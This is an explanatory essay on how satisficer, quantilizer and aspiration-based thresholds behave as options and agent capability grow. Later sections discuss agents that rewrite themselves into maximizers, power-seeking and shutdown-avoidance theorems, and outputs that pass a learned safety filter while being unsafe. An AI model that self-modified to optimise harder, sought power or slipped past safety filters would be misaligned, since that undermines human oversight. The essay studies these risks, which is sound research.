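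This matches the result for a margin with exponential values because the logarithms of Pareto values are exponentially distributed and taking logarithms turns a fraction into a margin. V(a) is at least 2/3 of V* when ln V(a) is within ln 1.5 of ln V*.

For uniform values, V* approaches its maximum of 10 as options are added. A margin of 1 then becomes in effect a fixed threshold of 9, and a fraction of 2/3 becomes a threshold of about 6.7. The table gives the typical threshold and the share of options that pass when n is large.

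| Threshold | Uniform, 0 to 10 | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 3 | 3; 70% pass | 3; 5.0% pass | 3; 11.1% pass |
| Margin of 1 | 9; 10% pass | ln n − 1; 2.7/n pass | √n − 1; about 1/n pass |
| 2/3 of the best | 6.7; 33% pass | 2/3 × ln n; about 0.9/n^(2/3) pass | 2/3 × √n; 2.25/n pass |
| Top 10% | 9; 10% pass | 2.3; 10% pass | 3.2; 10% pass |

A threshold set as a fraction of the range behaves like one set as a fraction of the best value in all three cases, because the worst value approaches the bottom of the distribution as options are added. The next table gives the average number of acceptable options among 1,000 and among 1,000,000.

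| Threshold | Uniform, 0 to 10 | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 3 | 700; 700,000 | 50; 49,787 | 111; 111,111 |
| Margin of 1 | 101; 100,001 | 2.7; 2.7 | 1.09; 1.003 |
| 2/3 of the best | 334; 333,334 | 9.0; 90 | 2.25; 2.25 |
| Top 10% | 100; 100,000 | 100; 100,000 | 100; 100,000 |

Daly (2025), in *Approximations for the number of maxima and near-maxima in independent data*, gives exact formulas that confirm two of the margin entries. For n uniform values between 0 and 1, the average number within a margin a of the highest, counting the highest itself, is 1 + an − a^n, so a margin of 0.1 admits an average of 101 out of 1,000 options. For the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly exponential, the average approaches e^a as n grows.

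The number of options that pass varies a lot around its average. With exponential values and a margin of 1, the chance that only the best option passes is e^(−1), or about 37%, however large n is. In other draws, several options are close enough to the best to pass as well.

### How crowded the top becomes

Sabhapandit and Majumdar show in *Density of near-extreme events* that the typical gap between the best and second-best values grows with n if high values become rare more slowly than in an exponential distribution, and shrinks if they become rare faster. As n grows, a margin therefore ends up accepting only the best option in the first case and more and more options in the second.

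The normal distribution belongs to the second group. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best value is typically about 3.1 among 1,000 options and 4.75 among a million. If the threshold is set 1 below the best value, we expect about 18 of the 1,000 options to exceed it, and nearly 90 of the million. The number of options above the threshold grows, but their share falls from about 2% to less than 0.01%.

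If value has an upper limit, the share of options that meet each kind of threshold eventually becomes constant, but this can take a very large number of options. Sabhapandit and Majumdar's examples include distributions in which the share of values within r of a limit of 10 is (r/10)^β. If β is 10, values near the limit are so rare that the best of 1,000 options is typically about 5 below it, and the best of a million is still about 2.5 below. With a margin of 1, the share settles at one in ten billion, and a million options are far too few to show this. In practice, the agent would see V* and its threshold rise with every large addition, much as if there were no limit.

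Real options are seldom independent. Sabhapandit and Majumdar found that their results for normal values still held in large simulated samples when nearby values were correlated, as long as the correlation faded with distance. They also tested their formula on about 4,000 years of reconstructed Siberian summer temperatures. It predicted reasonably well how many summers were close to the hottest one in blocks of 100 and 1,000 years. The formulas may not hold when most of the new options are near-copies of old ones.

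### Whether the level should rise

A fixed level can seem too low in a large set. With exponential values and a level of 3, an acceptable option is worth 4 on average, whether the agent has 1,000 options or a million. With a margin of 1 below the best option, the agent gets at least 6.5 on average from 1,000 options and at least 13.4 from a million. But acceptable options are rarer under the margin, so an agent examining options in random order would go through about a third of the set, on average, before finding one, compared with about 20 options under the fixed level.

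If examining an option has a cost, the fixed level can be the better rule. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, analyse an agent that knows the distribution of values, pays the same cost for each option it examines and can return to earlier ones. The agent should stop once it holds an option worth at least t, where t satisfies:

average gain over t from examining one more option = cost of examining it

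The best level is the one at which the average gain from examining one more option equals the cost of examining it. Neither quantity depends on the number of options, so adding options does not change the best level. For exponential values with mean 1, the average gain at level t is e^(−t), so a level of 3 is right if each examination costs about 0.05. At that cost, examining all of 1,000 options would cost about 50 to find a best value of about 7.5.

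### Acceptance levels in an experiment

Caplin and colleagues then tested whether people keep their level constant. New York University students chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. Each option had three operations in some sets and seven in others. The values came from an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4, cut off at $35, and the instructions included a graph of the distribution.

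In the main experiment, 76 students worked through 1,066 sets, with up to two minutes for each. They could change their selection at any time, and the researchers paid them for whichever option was selected at a random moment. This gave the students a reason to always select the best option they had found so far, so the researchers could see which values led them to stop searching and which led them to continue.

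The researchers estimated one acceptance level for each type of set from the choices of the 68 students who fitted an option-by-option search. The average best value and the shares in the table are calculated from the exponential distribution.

| Options | Average best value | Level, three operations | Share of values above it | Level, seven operations | Share of values above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
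| 10 | $11.70 | $9.54 | 9% | $6.36 | 20% |
| 20 | $14.40 | $11.18 | 6% | $9.95 | 8% |
| 40 | $17.10 | $15.54 | 2% | $10.84 | 7% |

The levels were lower for the harder sums, as the theory predicts for options that take more effort to examine. But they also rose with the number of options, which the theory does not predict. The students' behaviour fits neither a constant level nor a constant top share. Multiplying each share by the number of options gives about one acceptable option per set for the easier sums and two or three for the harder ones. A fixed margin below the best value produces a roughly constant number of acceptable options when values are exponentially distributed. A threshold set at a fraction of the best value fits about as well, and three set sizes are too few to distinguish the two. The students did not know the best value in a set, but they could have guessed it from the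 graph and the number of options.

The levels also rose in a version with no time limit, where payment depended only on the final choice. For the easier sums, they were $10.05 with 10 options, $11.73 with 20 and $16.38 with 40. The lowest and highest of these levels would both be optimal only if examining one more option cost a student the equivalent of about 32 cents in a set of 10 and less than 7 cents in a set of 40. For the harder sums, the level was about $8.40 with 10 or 20 options and $10.39 with 40.

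Some of these estimates rest on little data. The researchers counted a student as having stopped only if a better option remained in the set. In the main experiment, students found the best of ten easier sums in 89% of 123 rounds, which leaves at most 14 rounds of early stopping. The method also assumes that everyone shares the same level for a given type of set, apart from random variation. The estimated levels matched about 86% of decisions to stop or continue for the easier sums and 78% for the harder ones, compared with 50% for random stopping.

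Even with higher levels, the students fell further short of the best option in larger sets. The average shortfall rose from $0.42 with ten options to $2.26 with forty for the easier sums, and from $3.69 to $8.30 for the harder ones.

Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have brought a habit from everyday life into the laboratory. A shopper who does not know what is available learns something about it from each option, and may have reason to look at more options when the selection is large. The students had already been shown the distribution, so they could learn nothing more about it by looking at more options.

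## What happens when the agent becomes more capable

An agent can become more capable by gaining access to better outcomes, predicting more accurately, or searching through more options before it chooses. These three changes affect the thresholds differently.

### Better outcomes come within reach

Suppose practice doubles the value of each of the ten options, so that they run from 24 to 180. A change of units could produce the same numbers, but here the options really are twice as good. Raising a fixed threshold from 60 to 120 would therefore double the agent's standard.

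Before the change, the worst acceptable option was worth 61 under every definition, which is 29 less than the best.

| Threshold | New threshold | Options that pass | Shortfall of the worst acceptable option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 60 | 60 | 8 | 118 |
| Margin of 30 below the best | 150 | 2 | 16 |
| 2/3 of the best | 120 | 4 | 58 |
| Top 40%, equal weights | between 110 and 122 | 4 | 58 |

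When V* rises by one point, a fixed threshold stays the same, a threshold set a margin below V* rises by one point, and a threshold set at a fraction c of V* rises by c points. The effect on a quantile cutoff depends on how the agent improved. If every option's value doubles, the ranking doesn't change, so the same four options pass. If the agent instead gains a new option worth 300, the cutoff moves only if the base distribution D includes that option. When D describes what people usually do and nobody has ever taken the new option, the cutoff stays the same and a quantilizer never chooses that option. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer still averages 86, while the value of the best option has risen from 90 to 300.

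A more capable agent therefore gives up more by holding back. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects satisficers and quantilizers on similar grounds. It argues that they lose too much performance for the safety they add, because they restrict an agent's planning in every task, whether or not the task is dangerous. This is a forecast, and the same passage calls for more experiments on the trade-off between safety and performance.

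### When the best score rises from 0.5% to 70%

A made-up example shows how a rapid rise in the best value affects each threshold. Suppose several AI systems take the same difficult test in two successive years, and the best score rises from 0.5% to 70%.

| Threshold | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 50% | 50%, out of reach | 50%, met |
| 90% of the best | 0.45% | 63% |
| 10 points below the best | below zero, so every score passes | 60% |

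Under the 90% rule, a system that scores 0.48% is good enough in the first year but falls far short in the second, though the system itself has not changed. The fixed level cannot distinguish between systems in the first year, because all of them fail it. V* here means the best score that any tested system has reached, since the best scores may come from different systems rather than from one agent that improved. Because no score can exceed 100%, the threshold set by the 90% rule can never rise above 90%.

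### Better predictions

If the ten original values are in ten closed boxes, an agent that cannot tell the boxes apart expects 50.9 from each. Its expected values change as it learns to predict the contents, even though the contents stay the same.

| What the agent can predict | Highest expected value | Fixed level of 60 | Margin of 30 | 2/3 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.9 | none pass | all pass | all pass |
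| Which five boxes are the better half | 71.6 | 5 pass | 5 pass | 5 pass |
| The exact contents | 90 | 4 pass | 4 pass | 4 pass |

As the agent learns to predict which boxes are good, the fixed level goes from unattainable to attainable. The margin and fraction thresholds accept everything at first, then become stricter as V* rises. The average for a quantilizer with q = 0.4 and equal weights also rises, from 50.9 to 71.6 and then to 75.75.

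Better prediction can also lower a relative threshold if the agent used to treat rough estimates as true values. Suppose 1,000 options are all worth 50 and the estimation errors are normally distributed. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will be about 82 on average. An agent that accepts anything within 30 of the highest estimate then has a threshold of about 52, and it rejects more than half of the options even though all are equally good. If the standard deviation falls to 1, the highest estimate is about 53 and every option passes. With the larger errors, an agent with a fixed threshold of 60 would instead accept about 160 options that are worth only 50.

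### Wider search

*From Curiosity to Caution* gives a formula for the best of N random draws from a normal distribution. On average, the best value is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, and it approaches that bound as N grows. Increasing the number of draws from 10 to 10,000 only doubles the bound. If an agent accepts any option within a fixed margin of the best one it has found, its standard rises just as slowly.

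When the threshold is a fixed level, searching more options raises the chance of meeting it but doesn't change the threshold. Suppose the threshold is four standard deviations above the mean, which only about one option in 31,600 exceeds. An agent that can examine 1,000 options has a 3% chance of finding one, and an agent that can examine 100,000 has a 96% chance. If the agent stops at the first acceptable option, any remaining search capacity goes unused.

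This changes if the agent uses a fixed level as a filter and then maximizes something else among the options that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses a form of best-of-N sampling that works this way. A learned safety model discards the answers it classifies as unsafe, and the reward model then ranks the rest. "Safety hacking" means that the returned answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

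Suppose one in 10,000 of the answers that pass is unsafe, and the reward model scores unsafe answers highest. An agent that takes the first answer to pass picks an unsafe one 0.01% of the time. If it takes the highest-scoring of ten answers that pass, the figure is 0.1%, and for the highest-scoring of 10,000 it is 63%. The analysis proves that safety hacking can occur even as the share of unsafe answers that pass, and the average errors of both models, shrink towards zero.

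The paper also proves a limit that does not depend on N for any method that stays close to the distribution of answers that pass the filter, such as a quantilizer over those answers. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer returns an unsafe answer at most 0.1% of the time in this example, however many answers it can examine. Staying close to this distribution does not solve the problem if the filter lets many unsafe answers through, and even the cautious method that the paper proposes can show substantial safety hacking with some reward models.

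### Armstrong's argument about self-modification

An agent with a fixed level seems to have no reason to do more once it has reached the level, whatever it becomes capable of. Stuart Armstrong disputed this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His agent can rewrite itself, and it is content once its *expected* utility reaches a target. If it wants nine paperclips, a 90% chance of having made ten is enough. The argument has four steps:

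1. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes does not.
2. The agent can therefore expect at least as much utility if it turns itself into a maximizer as if it stays a satisficer. (The exception is when others would punish it for being a maximizer.)
3. So if some strategy would reach the target, becoming a maximizer and leaving the strategy to that maximizer would reach it too.
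4. If the strategy is complicated and rewriting is simple, rewriting is the easier way.

Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless someone has very carefully ruled out this kind of move.

The argument shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the agent, but not that the agent will do it, because an agent whose present plan already reaches the target has no need to change. Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer may fail to reach the target, and one of his readers gave an example.

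Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips. She is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she declines. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximizer would decline and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally meets her target only if she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

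The case depends on a very demanding target. No strategy gives Sally more than 9, so only the best strategy meets her target, and satisficing here is already optimizing. With a target of 8.5, she could stay as she is. She also doesn't have to become a maximizer in general, since committing to turn down the first offer would be enough. And if she chose a complete plan before the toss and kept to it, she would decline the 9 without rewriting anything.

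A more capable agent can more easily rewrite itself or take related steps, such as building a separate maximizer, which may keep going after its maker is satisfied. But if better outcomes come within reach while the level stays fixed, more of the ordinary plans will also reach that level, so cases like Sally's should become rarer. This does not help an agent with a small margin, because its threshold rises with V*.

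### Why a bounded utility function describes a different agent

Some of Armstrong's readers replied that a satisficer is really a maximizer whose utility stops increasing at the target. Such an agent would gain nothing from extra paperclips and so would have no reason to become an unlimited maximizer. But the two agents follow different rules:

- Armstrong's satisficer accepts any option for which E(paperclips) ≥ 9.
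- The bounded maximizer picks the option with the highest E(min(paperclips, 9)).

If both agents are offered a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips, Armstrong's satisficer accepts, because the expected number is 10. The bounded maximizer counts at most nine of the ten million, so it values the gamble at 0.000009 and would much rather have nine paperclips for certain. It also has good reason not to turn itself into an unlimited maximizer, which would take the gamble.

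So the reply succeeds for the bounded agent, but that agent never treats any probability of success as good enough. If it is 99.9% sure of having nine paperclips, it still prefers to be 99.99% sure. Armstrong imagines it obsessively counting the paperclips it already has. As it becomes more capable, it can find ever more elaborate ways to remove the remaining doubt. A designer could tell it to stop at 99%, but that is another fixed threshold, this time on probability, and Armstrong's argument still applies.

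Armstrong thought the rest of the disagreement was about words, since one kind of agent tends to become a maximizer and the other already is one. That seems premature, because showing that the first kind tends to do so requires a case like Sally's, or some reason why the agent would choose to rewrite itself rather than follow another acceptable plan.

### Minimal and extreme plans

In 2015, Armstrong argued that the real problem with a satisficer is that its behaviour is undefined. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of at least 0.5, and in one minute it can press a button that makes one paperclip, which is enough. But it could also turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. Both plans meet the threshold, because it doesn't restrict the agent to the minimum required, which is what we imagine a satisficer will do.

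We can compare the definitions by adding two plans that produce more paperclips: a factory that makes 1,000 and a scheme that uses most of the Earth's metal to make a trillion. The table shows which plans pass each definition as the agent learns to carry out more of them.

| Plans within reach | Fixed level of 0.5 | 2/3 of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Button | button | button |
| Button, factory | button, factory | factory |
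| Button, factory, Earth's metal | all three | Earth's metal |

With the fixed level, an extreme plan becomes permissible once the agent can carry it out. With the fraction, or with a margin of 0.5, the plan becomes compulsory. A quantilizer's choice depends on D. If D gives the button a probability of 99.9%, the factory 0.1% and the Earth's metal zero, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 presses the button 99% of the time and builds the factory 1% of the time.

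Setting a maximum as well as a minimum number of paperclips would rule out the factory and the use of the Earth's metal, but not the cream cheese plan, since it also yields exactly one paperclip. To exclude it, the designer needs a separate rule for choosing among acceptable plans.

### Quantile selection from one's own past behaviour

The quantilizer's protection relies on a D that stays the same. Suppose the agent instead keeps the top 10% of its own latest behaviour, treats the result as the new base distribution, and repeats. After one round it chooses from the top 10% of the original D. The second round keeps the top tenth of that, or 1% of D, and the third leaves 0.1%. In general:

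share of the original D that remains after k rounds = q^k

With each round, the limit on any option's probability loosens, from 10 times its probability under D to 100 and then 1,000 times, even though each round seems as mild as the last. In the ten-option example, with q = 0.5 and equal weights, the average value rises from 50.9 to 71.6, 82.8, 88.4 and then 90 after four rounds, when the agent has become a maximizer.

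*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that large errors in the score limit the benefit of an ever stricter quantile cutoff, much as they limit the benefit of best-of-N sampling. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the true goal, a stricter cutoff first stops helping and eventually makes results worse by the measure of the true goal. Three rounds of selection at a harmless-looking q = 0.1 could take an agent from the range where a stricter cutoff helps to the range where it does harm.

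Engineers use almost the same procedure to optimize. In the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, a program draws candidate solutions from a distribution, keeps the top share, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. A quantilizer that selects repeatedly can only reweight options that D already contains, whereas a fitted distribution can fail to reach the best options or extend well beyond D.

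Both can happen when the options are numbers, higher is better, and the first distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Three exact rounds with q = 0.1 leave the top 0.1%, which averages about 3.4. If the program fits both the mean and the standard deviation, the spread shrinks so fast that the mean never gets past about 3.0. If it updates only the mean and keeps the standard deviation at 1, a common way to keep the search going, the mean reaches about 5.3 after three rounds. The original distribution produced values that high about once in 14 million draws and the new one produces them half the time, so the limit of 1,000 times no longer holds.

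### Quantile selection at every step

The same compounding can occur within a single task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and uses q = 0.5 at each. Every step can double the probability of an action, so a sequence of ten actions can become 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as under D. To keep the overall factor at 2, the agent would need q = 0.93 at each step, which discards only the worst 7% of D.

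Whether the weaker limit matters depends on how harm arises. Suppose D takes a high-scoring action half the time at each step, while the stepwise quantilizer always takes one.

| Hidden harm | Under D | Quantilizer at each step | Quantilizer over whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster, if all ten actions are high-scoring | 1 in 1,024 | certain | at most 2 in 1,024 |
| A harm of 1 for each high-scoring action | 5 on average | 10 | at most 10 on average |

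Selecting at every step only doubles the total harm if each action causes its own separate harm, but it can remove the protection entirely if the harm comes from a combination of actions.

Carey avoids the problem by treating a whole policy as one option, so the ordinary limit of 1/q applies to the complete task. But two possible actions at each of 100 steps already give about 10^30 plans, too many to rank one by one.

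*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* replaces the hidden cost of a whole plan with an unknown penalty in the reward function, so that penalties add up over the task. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of a task in which each action leads to a new state with known probabilities.) This restriction lets an agent compute the best cautious policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and base each action on the current state alone. However, the penalty can represent a disaster that depends on a combination of ten actions only if the current state records the earlier ones.

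### What the retargetability theorems prove

Another argument about capable agents comes from Turner and Tadepalli (2022), who prove theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that cover satisficers and quantilizers as well as maximizers. A decision rule is retargetable if changing the goal can switch its choice from one group of outcomes to another. An agent has "power" in this sense if it is in a position to do well by many different goals, usually because many outcomes remain available.

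Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. The table counts how many of the six make survival more likely than death, and how many make it less likely.

| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equal | Death more likely |
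|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimizer (picks the worst outcome) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer with a level of 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer with a level of 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 2/3, equal weights | 2 | 4 | 0 |

In general, suppose a group of options B contains n copies of a smaller group A, meaning that swapping outcomes can turn A into n different parts of B without changing the full set of options. Then for every utility function, at least n times as many of its rearrangements favour B as favour A. Here n is 2.

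Averaged over the six assignments, every rule in the table gives Pac-Man a 2/3 chance of survival, and so does choosing at random. The result therefore does not measure how hard an agent optimizes. Satisficing does not reduce the tendency to survive, because that tendency comes from there being more outcomes in which Pac-Man survives than in which it dies.

The theorems assume that the choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options. They rely on Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picking uniformly at random from everything above a fixed level, and on their quantilizer's base distribution giving every option the same weight.

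The result can reverse when the weights are unequal. If D gives death a probability of 90% and each fruit 5%, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 is more likely to die than survive under all six assignments. A designer could use this to favour a safe outcome, such as shutting down, by giving it most of the weight.

The rule for choosing among acceptable options matters as much. Suppose an agent can bring about 1,000 outcomes, one of which is shutting down, and 400 of them reach its level. Averaged over all rearrangements of the utilities, a satisficer that chooses at random among the acceptable outcomes shuts down 0.1% of the time, as often as a maximizer. A satisficer that shuts down whenever that is acceptable does so in 40% of the rearrangements. Its choice depends on more than expected utilities, so the theorems do not cover it. A maximizer could use such a rule only to break ties.

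Turner and Tadepalli also connect retargetability to capability. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms finds a sword in them. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable in general, but call this speculation.

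The theorems count possible utility functions but do not show how likely training is to produce any particular one. A designer who picks goals carefully may end up with one of the exceptions. Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world. They also do not see how to extend their main theorem to some settings with infinitely many states and incomplete information, which the real world may resemble more closely than Pac-Man does.

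### Aspiration-based agents

If the choice among acceptable plans matters so much, an agent might be designed around it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) proposes an agent that tries to keep its expected total within a target range, called an aspiration. Unlike a fixed level, the range can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. The agent then uses other criteria, such as safety, to choose among the actions that meet the aspiration.

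Suppose an agent must buy between 4 and 5 kilograms of apples on average. From its present state, it could get anything from 0 to 10. With a single quantity to control, the method works as follows:

1. The agent picks any action it likes, perhaps because the action looks safe. Say it picks the market, where it can expect between 6 and 10 kilograms depending on what it does there.
2. It moves its target just far enough to fit that range, from 4–5 to 6–7.
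3. Because this target is too high, it also picks an action that errs the other way, such as a small shop where it can expect between 0 and 3. There the target becomes 2–3.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average back to 4–5. Here each gets 50%.
5. After acting, it adjusts the target to what it finds. Suppose it went to the market, which is equally likely to be well stocked (8 to 12 kilograms possible) or poorly stocked (4 to 8). It then aims for 8–9 or 4–5, which still averages 6–7.

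The agent repeats these steps until the task ends. Dima and colleagues prove that if the original target is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct, the expected total will be within the target. Each new target is one the agent can still achieve.

Although the agent does not maximize, it still has to work out what a maximizer and a minimizer would do. In the version with one quantity, it computes the highest and lowest expected totals for every state and action. Any two reference policies would be enough for the guarantee if one gave a total above the target and the other a total below it, but the extreme policies allow the widest choice of targets. With d quantities, such as apples, oranges and money, the agent needs d + 1 reference policies. In simulations on small random problems, the number of attempts needed to find them was roughly proportional to d, though Dima and colleagues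 have no proof of this.

When an agent becomes able to achieve better outcomes, the top of the feasible range rises but the target does not change. An agent that could now buy 1,000 kilograms still aims for 4 to 5 kilograms. However, if the designer sets the top of the target at V*, the agent is initially an ordinary satisficer that accepts anything above a minimum. The targets it later sets itself may still be below the maximum, so it avoids maximizing more often than a satisficer would.

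A target for the average does not rule out extreme behaviour by itself. A 45% chance of 10 kilograms and a 55% chance of nothing also averages 4.5. Nor does the target exclude the cream-cheese plan, which produces the right number of paperclips. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest several criteria for choosing actions:

- little variation in the total
- closeness to a default policy, such as what people normally do
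- low "disordering potential", a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings if it tried or malfunctioned

They advise against minimizing any of these outright, because that would bring back the problems of maximizing. The agent should instead choose at random, with higher probabilities for actions that score well.

So far, these criteria have been supported only by proofs and small simulations, which provide little evidence about whether they would stop a highly capable agent from causing harm. Better prediction helps this design more directly than wider reach does, because the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the agent's model. If the market in the example is always poorly stocked, the agent ends up with an average of 3 to 4 kilograms instead of 4 to 5, even though it follows every step correctly.
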